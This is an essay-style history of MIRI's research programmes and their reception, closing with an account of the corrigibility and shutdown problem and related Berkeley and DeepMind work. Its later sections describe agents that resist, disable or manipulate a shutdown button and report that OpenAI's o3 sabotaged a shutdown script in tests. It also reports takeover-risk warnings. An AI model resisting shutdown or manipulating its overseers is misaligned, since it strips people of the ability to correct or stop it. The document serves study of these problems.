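In December 2019, MIRI reported "steady progress" on the programme but was disappointed with the concrete results. Its strategy update a year later (MIRI, 2020) quoted Soares, who described the private research that had most excited him as an attempt to find practical foundations for alignable AI that did not rely on gradient descent. He wrote that this project had "at this point, largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep putting their main efforts there.

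Soares did not know whether MIRI had carried out the project badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was flawed. If MIRI had carried it out badly, a better-organised team might succeed with the same ideas. If the problem was very hard, the ideas might still work given decades. Only a flaw in the theory would be a reason to abandon the ideas, and many people at MIRI, including Soares, still had some hope for the theory. Because MIRI did not publish the ideas, outsiders could not work out which explanation was right or avoid repeating the same mistakes.

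He was clearer about the timing, saying that MIRI was giving up then because the work was going too slowly, given how soon AGI might arrive and how hard alignment seemed. This was an awkward outcome, because MIRI had expected that keeping its research private would speed it up significantly. Publishing might have slowed the research even more, but without it MIRI lost outside criticism that might have revealed a problem sooner.

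The change affected much of the institute. MIRI expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020, partly because of the pandemic, and its team was larger than in any other year between 2019 and 2024. Some staff on the private projects left, some tried to rescue the research, and others moved on to new experiments. The change did not make MIRI's leaders more sympathetic to their critics. They remained pessimistic about most other alignment proposals and did not expect their next direction to resemble anything popular outside MIRI.

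### How agent foundations came to share the verdict

In the same update, MIRI also reported new work on agent foundations and named Scott Garrabrant's "Cartesian frames" as one of the two most interesting things it had published that year. Garrabrant started with a set of possible worlds and asked how one might divide responsibility for them between an agent and its environment, without assuming a fixed boundary between the two. A frame consists of a set A of options for the agent, a set E of options for the environment, and a rule that gives the resulting world for each pair. If a person chooses whether to carry an umbrella and the weather determines whether it rains, A and E have two members each and there are four resulting worlds. One could also divide the same worlds by treating the person's hand as the agent and the rest of the person as part of the environment. This makes it possible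 to study how one agent can be part of another, a question MIRI had raised in *Embedded Agency*.

The other was infra-Bayesianism, Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel's approach to reasoning with sets of probability distributions. The *Journal of Applied Logics* also published a paper by Kosoy and Appel on optimal estimators, the subject of an unfinished draft that had received very mixed reviews in 2016. MIRI warned that its public work was not representative of its research as a whole, but this work suggests that it had not abandoned the programme.

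Even so, someone soon started an online discussion, believing that MIRI was giving up on its current approach to agent foundations. Bensinger, who worked on MIRI's communications, replied that MIRI was scaling back the new research directions, not agent foundations. The person who started the discussion then explained that they had used "agent foundations" broadly, for any research into the basic nature of agency. Bensinger meant the 2014 agenda and the problems of embedded agency that had grown out of it.

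MIRI had made this misunderstanding easy. Soares had written in 2018 that the new directions approached the same sort of problem from different angles, and were "quite contiguous" with agent foundations. Readers knew MIRI for agent foundations and had never seen the private research, so when they heard that MIRI's research had failed, they naturally thought of agent foundations. MIRI's newsletter made clear that Soares meant the directions begun in 2017, but the phrase "largely failed" is easier to remember than the project it referred to. One later online profile of MIRI lists "Agent foundations failed" among the reasons for the institute's pessimism about technical work.

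In 2022 MIRI's Bensinger made a broader statement, writing that Soares and Yudkowsky felt their past alignment research had failed and knew of no new direction promising enough to focus on. When a reader expressed surprise, he explained that MIRI's projects had produced results and that some were still doing so, but that "the fruit is being borne too slowly" for the two leaders to think the work would decide whether humanity survived. He noted that neither of them had checked his account. His explanation still shows how someone at MIRI could call the research a failure without thinking its theories were wrong.

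### The end of the agent-foundations team

In January 2024, MIRI's new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced that policy and public communication would now come before research. He wrote that the whole field, including MIRI, had made little technical progress compared with what was probably necessary. He also wrote that MIRI had supported both agent foundations and the 2017 research on a smaller scale in 2021 and 2022. One colleague disagreed in a footnote, arguing that research was still what MIRI did best. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) repeated that the institute would continue to support some technical research, but had become more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment "in time".

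Two months later, MIRI's *June 2024 Newsletter* (2024) announced that Garrabrant and the rest of the agent-foundations team would leave at the end of the month to work independently. MIRI praised the team's "stellar work" and explained that Soares and Yudkowsky had become increasingly pessimistic about such research producing significant results "within the relevant timeframes". It had considered changing the team's focus or continuing to host it as a separately funded group, but decided against both. Abram Demski wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that MIRI had "eliminated" the team, and that the process leading to this decision had taken up much of his research time that year.

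MIRI did not specify the relevant timeframe, but in an autumn 2023 poll its researchers gave a median estimate of nine years until AGI. One estimated 52 years, but most estimated less than ten. The agent-foundations agenda was about ten years old when the team left, so on the median forecast it had slightly less time remaining than it had already used. By then it had produced logical induction and reflective oracles, but no agreed theory of logical counterfactuals and no method for aligning a real system.

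A lack of time is a different objection from a flaw in the theory, but the two are connected. Whether nine years is enough depends on how far a theory is from being useful, and a programme that seemed close to an answer would have kept its funding. In the comments on the June newsletter, Bensinger said that MIRI's leaders did not have enough "aggregate hope" in agent foundations to continue supporting it, although he considered its existence a net benefit. They were judging the programme's chances of success as well as the time available, but this did not imply that the theorems were false or the questions misguided.

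One commenter asked why MIRI would drop this research while campaigning for a halt to AI development, since a halt is meant to provide extra time and slow theoretical work needs it. Bensinger replied that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research and was open to projects that would be valuable with or without a halt, but he did not really explain why agent foundations was not one of them. The commenter's objection is strong if time was the only problem, so the leaders' decision suggests that they also doubted the work would succeed with more time, or at least thought the money would do more good elsewhere.

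MIRI had come to agree with Open Philanthropy's advisers, who thought in 2016 that agent foundations was unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI fairly soon. However, Soares and Yudkowsky thought the machine-learning methods the advisers favoured would also fail, and they wanted governments to stop the AI race.

Some of the researchers found other support. ALTER (2024), an Israeli nonprofit, reported that its American sister project had hired Appel as MIRI moved away from mathematical work on AI safety. One supporter of the Garrabrant group drafted an open letter against the split, but after talking to the team decided that the group would be better off raising its own money than staying at an institute that had lost hope in its work.

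### What MIRI said afterwards

In December 2025 MIRI held its first fundraiser in six years, mainly to pay for its campaign against superintelligent AI. MIRI (2025) said it still supported a small amount of in-house technical alignment research. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum asked for a list of what MIRI had produced in recent years and what the work had cost, and complained that MIRI had kept most of its work from the public.

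Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee, answered that people overestimated how much MIRI had withheld for fear of speeding up AI, and that this was not why it did not publish full lists of its output. He considered the agent-foundations team "a slam dunk at the time", because it had produced a lot of good research and many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency. He contrasted this with a large research push in "2020/2021", which he thought had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing. The dates do not quite match the programme begun in 2017, so he may have meant its last phase or something that followed it. He clearly did not think that agent foundations was the research that had failed, though he was giving his own opinion and not MIRI's, and an employee answering questions during a fundraiser has an obvious reason to be generous.

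MIRI has not published a full account of the private research or of why it failed. After the team left in 2024, one of the first commenters on the announcement asked for a similar account of agent foundations. In late 2026, the recent items on MIRI's updates page are about policy and public persuasion, including a memo on China and a giveaway of 1,000 electronic copies of Yudkowsky and Soares's book.

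## Whether association with MIRI deterred researchers from AI safety

When Open Philanthropy explained its 2016 grant to MIRI, it wrote that MIRI's way of talking about alignment had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the problem. It added that some were reluctant to work on the risks of advanced AI "for fear of being associated with MIRI and its ideas". This is the most direct claim on record that opinions of MIRI's research changed how people treated other work on AI safety.

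Open Philanthropy thought MIRI risked deterring researchers from AI safety because of its manner, not its theorems, although it doubted the theorems' value elsewhere in the same document. It called MIRI's communication idiosyncratic and undiplomatic, said that unprofessional behaviour by MIRI staff had created similar risks, and expected more such problems. Open Philanthropy's staff talked to many AI researchers and were well placed to hear such complaints. But it gave no figures, described no incidents and named nobody who had stayed away, so readers cannot tell how many complaints its staff had heard.

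### What would count as evidence

Researchers could have thought badly of MIRI for at least three reasons. They might have considered its mathematics weak or irrelevant, disliked how its staff wrote and behaved, or found its warnings of catastrophe absurd. MIRI could have responded to the first two by publishing more conventional papers or being more diplomatic, without changing its views. But if the warnings were the problem, anyone who gave them would have met much the same reaction, and MIRI could have avoided it only by not discussing the danger it was trying to prevent.

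An experiment could separate these causes, though nobody seems to have run one. Researchers would read different versions of the same argument for working on alignment. Some versions would name MIRI as the author and others a respected professor, and some would leave out human extinction or agent foundations.

Each possible harm would also produce different evidence. If MIRI's reputation made researchers dismiss alignment, those who knew of MIRI should find the arguments less convincing than similar researchers who had never heard of it. If it made individuals avoid the field, some people who accept the arguments should say they stayed away because colleagues might connect them with MIRI. If people lost grants or jobs because of it, some funding reviewers or employers should mention the connection when explaining their decisions. Open Philanthropy claimed only that researchers had dismissed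 the problem or avoided the work.

Even if MIRI's reputation deterred enough researchers to do serious harm, the effect could be hard to detect. About 26,000 people were first author of a paper at a leading AI conference between 2016 and 2020. If MIRI's reputation had kept one in a thousand of them out of AI safety, the field would have lost 26 researchers, several times the four to six that Open Philanthropy considered paying for in 2016. But a random sample of 100 first authors would have only about a 10% chance of including any of those 26.

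### Interviews with machine-learning researchers

Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022. Gates found 92 of them through papers submitted to NeurIPS or ICML, and the other five through recommendations. The invitations asked about the benefits and risks of AI but did not mention AI safety, so opinions of it should have had little effect on who replied. But Gates reported a very low response rate, which probably made the sample friendlier than average.

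Of the 97 researchers interviewed, 76% had heard of AI safety but only 41% had heard of AI alignment. Those who had not heard of alignment are unlikely to have been avoiding it out of embarrassment about MIRI. In a comment under *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, Gates also wrote that most had not thought much about the world more than 50 years ahead.

Gates asked the researchers about two arguments MIRI had long made. One is that highly intelligent systems will fail to pursue exactly what their designers intended, and the other is that such systems will have an incentive to stop people from shutting them off. At some point in the conversation, 55 of the 97 accepted the first argument, and 55 accepted the second. Those who disagreed often expected developers to solve such problems in the normal course of their work, or to catch them in testing. Some pointed out that people have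 alignment problems too. A researcher could raise these objections without having any opinion of MIRI.

Gates also recorded whether 55 people would work on alignment, and 13 were potentially interested. Almost all of the 13 wanted to learn more first, or wanted a specific research question or some incentive. Those not interested mostly had other priorities or skills, wanted to see examples of the problem in current systems, or did not feel close enough to the forefront of research. Fear for their reputation was not among the main reasons Gates listed. This is some evidence against widespread avoidance for reputational reasons, but Gates tended to skip the question with people who had rejected the arguments, and few people like to tell an interviewer that they worry about what their colleagues think.

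Among people who answered Gates's survey, 37% of those who had heard of AI safety were interested in long-term safety research or already doing it, compared with 10% of those who had not. This suggests that a bad reputation did not do much damage, since it should have made people who had heard of AI safety harder to recruit. But only about 50 people answered, and people who are interested in a subject are more likely to have heard of it.

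The only hint of MIRI's circle in the interviews is that six people brought up paperclips, a reference to a thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips turns everything it can reach into them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the example famous, and Yudkowsky has often used it. The tally does not show whether the six found it illuminating or silly.

Marius Hobbhahn found clearer signs that researchers worried about their reputations. *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety* (2022) describes 100 to 200 conversations, mostly with doctoral students, that he had while studying in Tübingen, Germany. They ranged from brief chats beside a conference poster to long discussions. Most people were more open to the subject than he had expected, but they disliked alarmism. They were less likely to take him seriously when he began with human extinction, and more interested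 when he began with a technical problem, such as how hard it is to see what a neural network is doing.

They also knew that working on safety could hurt their careers. Doctoral students need publications, and Hobbhahn wrote that academics often saw the field as "not serious" or "too abstract". Open Philanthropy described similar avoidance. Agent foundations may have helped make the field look abstract, and predictions of extinction may have helped make it look unserious. But Hobbhahn did not mention MIRI, and even if a field's founders are tactful, a doctoral student has good reason to be wary of it when it has few professors and places to publish.

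Hobbhahn's colleagues tended to ignore blog posts about safety but took papers seriously, even before peer review. MIRI had explained much of its thinking in blog posts, and that format alone probably lost it academic readers. However, Hobbhahn also found that people who came to agree that AI safety was a very big problem rarely changed what they worked on. Many preferred to describe their existing research so that it sounded more like safety. A better reputation might therefore have made academics more sympathetic to the field without bringing many of them into it.

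If association with MIRI had deterred established researchers the most, they should also have been the least sympathetic to AI safety, but the evidence on this is mixed. Hobbhahn found that senior academics were the quickest to dismiss the problem, though he had talked to only a few professors. *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field building insights* (2022) used data from AI Impacts, a group that surveys AI researchers, and likewise found more sympathy for alignment research among people with five years' experience or less. But in Gates's interviews, the researchers who accepted both arguments tended to have more influential publications and to work at higher-ranked universities. Gates's team checked many correlations, so some of these may be due to chance.

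### What the surveys asked

In *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* (2022), Gates and Collin Burns asked roughly 28 randomly selected researchers who had published at the major conferences NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR to read or watch eight introductions to AI safety. The participants rated each one from 1 to 7 for how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was.

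The researchers' favorite introduction was by Jacob Steinhardt, one of the technical advisers in the 2016 review. It argued that AI systems can change in kind as they grow larger. The researchers gave low scores to Ajeya Cotra's explanation of why alignment could be hard with deep learning, and the lowest to a talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on the risk that AI systems will seek power. In their comments, several wanted to hear from AI researchers and see empirical evidence, and disliked philosophical approaches and an emphasis on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster).

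A MIRI paper would probably have done badly with these readers, especially one about an ideal agent with unlimited computing power, but this is a guess because none of the eight introductions came from MIRI. The readers also knew who had written each piece, so the study cannot show whether they were reacting to the author or the content. They may have liked Steinhardt's because he was a machine-learning researcher, because it contained less philosophy, or because it was less frightening. They read the pieces in a fixed order, which could have affected their ratings. The sample was also small, so slight differences could easily be chance, such as the one between the average ratings for how much readers liked Steinhardt's piece (5.7) and a talk by Gates (5.4).

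AI Impacts surveyed far more people, with 352 researchers responding in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. In all three surveys, the median researcher gave a 5% chance that the long-run effect of advanced AI would be extremely bad, with human extinction as the example. The share who thought society should give AI safety research more priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 69% in 2022. In a separate survey of 524 authors from two leading conferences, a strong majority agreed.

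By this measure, therefore, researchers did not become more dismissive of AI safety over time. But AI Impacts defined safety research broadly enough to include work on making ordinary systems more understandable, so someone could support it and still think alignment was nonsense. It also attributed the argument that AI might pose a serious risk to Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of the standard AI textbook. The answers therefore show how researchers respond to the argument when it comes from a highly respected colleague, and they might have responded differently if it had come from Yudkowsky.

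In 2025 another researcher surveyed 111 AI experts to find out why some were sceptical, noting that earlier surveys had not examined the beliefs behind scepticism or measured familiarity with AI safety. 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same things, such as resources and their own survival. This idea had been central to the case for AI risk for well over a decade, so many experts seem to have formed their opinions without coming across the arguments in any detail.

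None of these surveys and interviews reported what researchers thought of MIRI or agent foundations. They show that many researchers disliked alarm and philosophy, and that many others knew very little about the subject, but they cannot show how much MIRI contributed to either.

### The argument that MIRI did harm

In their 2022 series of posts, "Pragmatic AI Safety", Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside wrote that "safety" and "value alignment" were generally toxic words among machine-learning researchers. They said that researchers often derided talk of superintelligence as science fiction, and that many rolled their eyes when someone mentioned alignment. Hendrycks, who was then in the last year of a doctorate at Berkeley and had published widely in machine learning, based this mostly on his own experience. He also counted the safety papers at NeurIPS 2021 and found that they made up about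 2% of the total.

Hendrycks and Woodside thought safety researchers were partly to blame for their community's unpopularity, because they complained a great deal and had contributed few good papers. They also criticised older approaches centred on mathematics and imagined future systems. They thought these approaches had made little progress and gave large numbers of ordinary researchers nothing to do. They did not mention MIRI in explaining the unpopularity, but their description of the older work fits agent foundations well.

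Hendrycks had already changed how he wrote to suit this audience. In 2021 he, Nicholas Carlini, John Schulman and Steinhardt published *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, a list of research problems. Hendrycks later explained that the paper did not fully discuss existential risk because many academic readers would not have been receptive to it. This is better evidence than a survey answer, since four established researchers left out part of the case for their work. They played down extinction but kept the technical problems, which suggests that the warnings were a greater obstacle than the mathematics. The resistance they expected from readers did not stop them from doing the research.

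Losing researchers early could have had lasting effects. Hendrycks and Woodside argued that any safety technique invented in the late 2000s would have been useless by 2022, because deep learning had replaced the methods of the time. But someone who began working on safety in 2009 might have been a professor with students by 2022. If MIRI put off even a few such people while it was one of the subject's most prominent advocates, the field also lost any students they would have trained.

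People who work on AI safety have made similar criticisms of their own movement. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 experts about the state of the field, including its mistakes. Some thought the movement had relied too much on theoretical argument, been too insular, and put people off with strange or extreme views. Nobody from MIRI took part. The experts had all stayed in the field, so they could give only second-hand accounts of the people it had put off.

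In 2017, Daniel Dewey expected most of the value of Open Philanthropy's grants for technical safety research to come from increasing the number of people who understood both machine learning and the risks of advanced AI. He thought HRAD was much less useful for this than other alignment research, because it had little support among AI researchers. A grant for work on current learning systems might attract several students who already knew the methods, whereas a grant for HRAD would mostly pay for work that few of them wanted to join.

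Dewey was comparing ways to spend money and did not argue that HRAD drove anyone away. A programme can fail to attract machine-learning researchers without making them less willing to work on something else. He also warned against using recruitment as an excuse to fund research that was attractive but unlikely to help, because he thought the best topics for recruiting would also be among the most promising.

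### The argument that MIRI did little harm, or helped

Machine-learning researchers had reasons unrelated to MIRI to distrust talk of superintelligence. AI had been through several "winters", in which funders lost patience after researchers promised too much. Hendrycks and Woodside thought this history had made it less acceptable to talk about human-level AI, and compared the subject's reputation to that of nuclear fusion. Academics who remembered a winter might have dismissed Yudkowsky's predictions, but they would probably have dismissed anyone else's too. Hobbhahn likewise suspected that senior researchers were sceptical because they had so often seen AI fall short of what was promised.

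MIRI also attracted people. Open Philanthropy expected its support for MIRI to increase the number of technical researchers who thought carefully about safe AI. It guessed that these researchers would do more good at the leading AI laboratories, but it did not expect its support to draw many of them away. It credited MIRI with inspiring or helping other researchers it considered useful, and with early support for two organisations it funded, the Center for Applied Rationality and SPARC, a summer programme for mathematically talented students. It also saw MIRI's pessimism as an advantage, because it thought some people in the field should focus on how standard approaches could go wrong.

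This is compatible with Open Philanthropy's complaint about fear of association, because MIRI could easily have attracted some people to the field and deterred others. It might have drawn in a young mathematician who enjoyed puzzles about self-reference and put off a doctoral student in computer vision. Open Philanthropy did not estimate which group was larger. The people who joined are much easier to count, because they wrote papers and appeared on staff pages.

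There is little evidence that association with MIRI cost anyone funding. Dewey wrote in 2017 that technical AI safety work outside HRAD was not generally short of funds but had needed more of the funder's staff time. Some researchers may still have lost academic jobs or grants from ordinary science agencies because of the association, but neither Open Philanthropy nor Hobbhahn gave an example. Christiano's early work with MIRI did not hold back his career, though he may have been talented enough to succeed despite an association that would have hurt someone else.

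Whether MIRI did harm overall also depends on what it is compared with. Open Philanthropy knew of writing by MIRI that discussed alignment at length as early as 2001, and believed very few others were paying the problem much attention at that time. MIRI probably deterred some researchers who would have joined the field if it had made the same arguments more tactfully. But the field may well have gained more researchers than if MIRI had never existed, because there was little other discussion of alignment in MIRI's early years.

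Open Philanthropy's claim is believable, since some researchers probably did stay away, but there is no good evidence that many did. If any stayed away, the mathematics was probably the least important reason, because very few of them had read it. MIRI's manner and its warnings are more likely causes. The evidence is stronger for the warnings, since both the academics Hobbhahn spoke to and the readers in Gates and Burns's study disliked an emphasis on catastrophe even when it came from other people.

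### MIRI's advocacy since 2023

Later opinions of MIRI are even weaker evidence of how researchers viewed agent foundations, because since 2023 MIRI has been known mainly for trying to stop the development of smarter-than-human AI. In March 2023 Yudkowsky called in *TIME* magazine for an indefinite worldwide ban on large AI training runs, and wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Far more people read this article than had read "Logical Induction", so someone who now calls MIRI extreme is probably referring to the airstrikes rather than to its agent-foundations research.

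MIRI's supporters disagreed about how it should address the public. When MIRI announced in 2024 that it would put policy and communication ahead of research, one commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum praised Malo Bourgon's calm manner on a podcast and hoped he could persuade Yudkowsky to adopt it, because Yudkowsky's *TIME* article had not seemed professional enough. But the Existential Risk Observatory, which studies how to communicate existential risks, had measured the article's effect on readers and reported fairly good results. An article that persuades the public may still embarrass a doctoral student who has to explain her research to sceptical colleagues.

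Another commenter worried about a different harm, predicting that MIRI would gain little political influence but would dissuade people from technical research. A student persuaded by MIRI's leaders that nobody was likely to solve alignment in time might reasonably campaign for a halt instead, or do something else entirely. Surveys of people who dislike MIRI would miss this effect, because it would occur among people who trust MIRI.

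In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Bart Selman, a Cornell computer scientist and former president of the main professional association for AI, endorsed it, although he doubted that AI was on course to cause human extinction. He said his doubt might be a failure of imagination, and he thought the book's proposals for international safeguards deserved serious consideration. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also worked at OpenAI, praised the book as an honest statement of their fears and proposed policies. But he objected to its sharp division between a time before AI is dangerous and a time when it is too late to act, because he expected progress to be more continuous and to give people chances to learn from mistakes.

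Selman and Barak took the book seriously and disagreed with its level of certainty. Their responses were more respectful than Open Philanthropy's 2016 complaint might suggest, but two people's responses don't show how researchers in general reacted. They were also judging the book's forecast and policies, which a reader could accept or reject whatever they thought of agent-foundations work such as reflective oracles.

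By then many prominent researchers were giving their own warnings. In May 2023 Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, pioneers of deep learning, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Two years earlier, Hendrycks and his co-authors had thought it wiser not to discuss this risk fully in a paper for academics. It is hard to say how much the statement was due to AI's dramatic improvement in the meantime and how much to years of argument by MIRI and others.

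The warnings have since become more severe. In November 2026, shortly after joining the board of the OpenAI Foundation, Christiano gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto. According to Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, he began by saying that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He meant that AI systems would be in charge of what happens on Earth, and that a person would be as powerless to stop them as to stop the US military. He thought many people could well die as a result. He put the risk of a takeover in the coming year at about 10% and thought AI laboratories should stop their work on algorithms "right now" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). Hinton warned at the same event that superintelligence was closer than people had expected and that nobody knew how to keep it under control (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*).

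Christiano's estimate is lower than Yudkowsky and Soares's, but it is still a warning that AI may soon take control from humanity, and he gave it as a board member of one of the leading AI organisations. Extreme warnings evidently no longer exclude someone from the mainstream, at least if that person already has standing there. AI systems in 2016 gave researchers much less reason to believe such a warning, so they might have rejected it even from a more tactful messenger. But the speaker's standing clearly matters to some listeners. Wells, a Canadian journalist, admitted that he had been reading about AI risks only distractedly, and wrote that hearing about them from two of the world's top experts made them feel "more real and urgent".

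## MIRI-linked ideas that machine-learning researchers took up

MIRI's researchers helped to define or publicise corrigibility, value alignment and inner alignment. Machine-learning researchers took up all three, usually after somebody had restated them in terms of learning algorithms. This is evidence against the idea that association with MIRI made researchers avoid a subject, since the subjects closest to MIRI should then have been avoided most. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 list of research problems that avoided MIRI's way of talking, is a useful comparison.

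### The shutdown problem

In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues asked how to build an AI system that lets its programmers correct it. By default, a system that pursues a goal has a reason to resist correction, because it will achieve less of its current goal if someone switches it off or gives it a different one. It has this reason even if it knows that its programmers meant to give it a different goal. Three of the four authors worked at MIRI, and the fourth, Stuart Armstrong, at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They presented the paper at a workshop of AAAI, a major AI conference.

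"Corrigibility" studies the simplest kind of correction, a shutdown button. The agent acts once, the programmers press the button or don't, and the agent acts again. The programmers have written one utility function for normal work, Uₙ, which may contain mistakes, and another, Uₛ, which rewards shutting down. They want to combine the two so that the agent shuts down when someone presses the button, but doesn't try to cause or prevent a press. Any machines the agent builds should also obey the button, and the agent should do its normal work unless someone presses it.

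The obvious combination is to score the agent by Uₙ if nobody presses the button and by Uₛ if somebody does. But the programmers then have to decide how many points a shutdown is worth. Suppose that normal work is worth 10 points and the programmers will press the button with a probability of 50%. By giving up one point's worth of work, the agent can lower that probability to 10% or raise it to 90%. Its expected scores are:

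| Points for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Make a press less likely | Make a press more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 8.3 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

If shutting down is worth too little to the agent, it will use resources to stop people from pressing the shutdown button. If shutting down is worth too much, the agent will use resources to get the button pressed, and if it cannot reach the button, it may do something harmful so that its programmers will press it. Making shutting down and continuing to work equally valuable works only until circumstances change. For example, an agent that wins the lottery can achieve much more by working, so it again has a reason to avoid shutdown.

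Utility indifference, the proposal of Armstrong's that Yudkowsky later praised for giving people a definite problem to solve, keeps the two values equal as circumstances change. If someone presses the button, the agent receives Uₛ plus a correction that depends on its first action a:

f(a) = E[Uₙ | no press; a] − E[Uₛ | press; a].

The expected score of a is then E[Uₙ | no press; a] whether or not anyone presses the button. The agent no longer gives up score to change the chance of a press, but it also chooses its first action as if nobody will ever press the button. Soares and colleagues proved that it would not give up even the smallest amount of score to make sure that the machines it builds can be shut down. For example, an agent writing software for construction equipment would leave out the shutdown code to save a moment's work.

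The agent also has an incentive to manage the news. Suppose it gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches, it expects 5 points. It could instead build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so E[Uₙ | no press] is 10, and the agent builds the arm. Soares and colleagues noticed that the agent's reasoning resembles evidential decision theory, and suggested that a better way of reasoning about counterfactuals might fix the problem. Corrigibility was therefore partly connected to the decision theory that most machine-learning researchers ignored.

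They also rejected penalising the agent for deception, because the agent would then look for ways to influence its programmers that the definition of deception did not cover. They likened this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. The paper ended without a solution, but it gave other researchers a small problem they could understand without mathematical logic.

### From the button to learning algorithms

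Laurent Orseau had worked on embedded agents before MIRI published its agenda, and by 2016 he was at Google DeepMind. He and Armstrong turned the shutdown problem into a question about existing learning algorithms. MIRI described Armstrong as one of its research associates when it announced their paper.

In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong imagined a robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes in a warehouse and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. Half the time it rains, and a person has to shut the robot down and carry it indoors, so it gets no reward for the trip. The average reward for a trip is therefore 0.5, less than for sorting, and the robot learns to stay inside, although its owners would prefer it to fetch boxes.

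Orseau and Armstrong's solution was to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's own behaviour, not as something the world does to it. Whether the interruption still distorts what the robot learns depends on the algorithm. Q-learning estimates an action's value as if the robot will next take the action that looks best, whatever it really does. Sarsa, a similar algorithm, uses the action the robot actually takes next, so a forced shutdown lowers its estimate of the actions that led there. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is already safely interruptible and that Sarsa needs only a simple modification. In their proofs, the button sometimes fails, though less and less often, so that the robot can explore enough to learn its task.

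Like the indifferent agent, the resulting learner acts as if nobody will interrupt it again, so it has no reason to disable the button, but also no reason to repair a broken one. Even so, the result is much closer to ordinary machine learning than MIRI's paper was, and DeepMind was open about its interest. In an announcement by the University of Oxford, Orseau called the collaboration "one of the first steps toward AI Safety research".

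Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Stuart Russell and a fourth colleague, all at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). They described MIRI's shutdown problem as similar in spirit to theirs, but said that its best outcome was a robot indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. They sought instead to give the robot a positive reason to leave the switch alone, and did so by making it uncertain about what people want.

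In the game, a robot is considering an action whose value to a human is U. The human knows U but the robot does not. The robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, a rational human will allow the action when U is positive and switch the robot off when U is negative. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that U is 10 and a 40% chance that it is −10:

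| Robot's choice | If the action is good | If the action is bad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act immediately | 10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for the human | 10 | 0 | 6 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that letting a rational human decide is never worse for the robot than acting immediately or switching itself off, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The human's choice gives the robot information about the action's value, which an accidental shutdown would not.

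The result is less reassuring if people make mistakes. If the human in the example judges the action correctly with probability q, waiting is worth 10q − 4, which is more than 2 only if q is above 60%. If the robot is already 99% sure that the action is good, waiting is better only if the human is right more than 99% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accepted that a robot should sometimes refuse to wait. A driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. They proved that if a robot is certain about U, waiting is optimal only if the human is perfectly rational.

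MIRI had anticipated a deeper problem, which Soares and colleagues illustrated with an uncertain agent whose programmers had told it to maximise people's inner satisfaction. The agent would welcome information about whether opiates or stimulants worked better, but it would resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people. It is uncertain about how to achieve its goal, but not about whether its programmers described the goal correctly. The Berkeley result therefore improves on indifference only for a robot that starts out uncertain about the goal itself, and the proof does not explain how to build one.

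The version of *The Off-Switch Game* published at IJCAI, another major AI conference, cites both MIRI's paper and Orseau and Armstrong's. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024), a paper by philosophers, proposes giving AI systems the goal of being shut down, so that a system that escaped human control would switch itself off. It discusses an objection from Soares and colleagues, whose theorems show that an agent that values shutdown too highly may manipulate people to bring about its shutdown.

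In 2025 the problem moved from theory to experiments on language models. Palisade Research, a nonprofit, reported that OpenAI's o3 model sometimes sabotaged a script that was about to shut it down, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. Researchers at Google DeepMind replied that the instructions were ambiguous, and that the model stopped resisting when they told it clearly that shutdown took priority over its task. The two groups disagree about what the model was trying to do, a question that did not arise in the 2015 paper because it specified the agent's utility function.

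### Value alignment at Berkeley

Russell made value alignment a respectable topic in academic AI. He already had a suitable tool in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the reward someone is pursuing from their behavior. He and Andrew Ng had published algorithms for it in 2000. In 2016 he founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. That year, Open Philanthropy awarded about $5.6 million over five years to launch the center and gave MIRI $500,000.

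Russell's group reformulated the problem as a game in which a person and a robot both try to achieve the person's goals, but only the person knows those goals, so the robot has to learn them from what the person does. The off-switch game is a small example of this setup. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Russell argued that AI researchers should stop building machines that pursue fixed objectives and should instead make uncertainty about human preferences part of the basic design.

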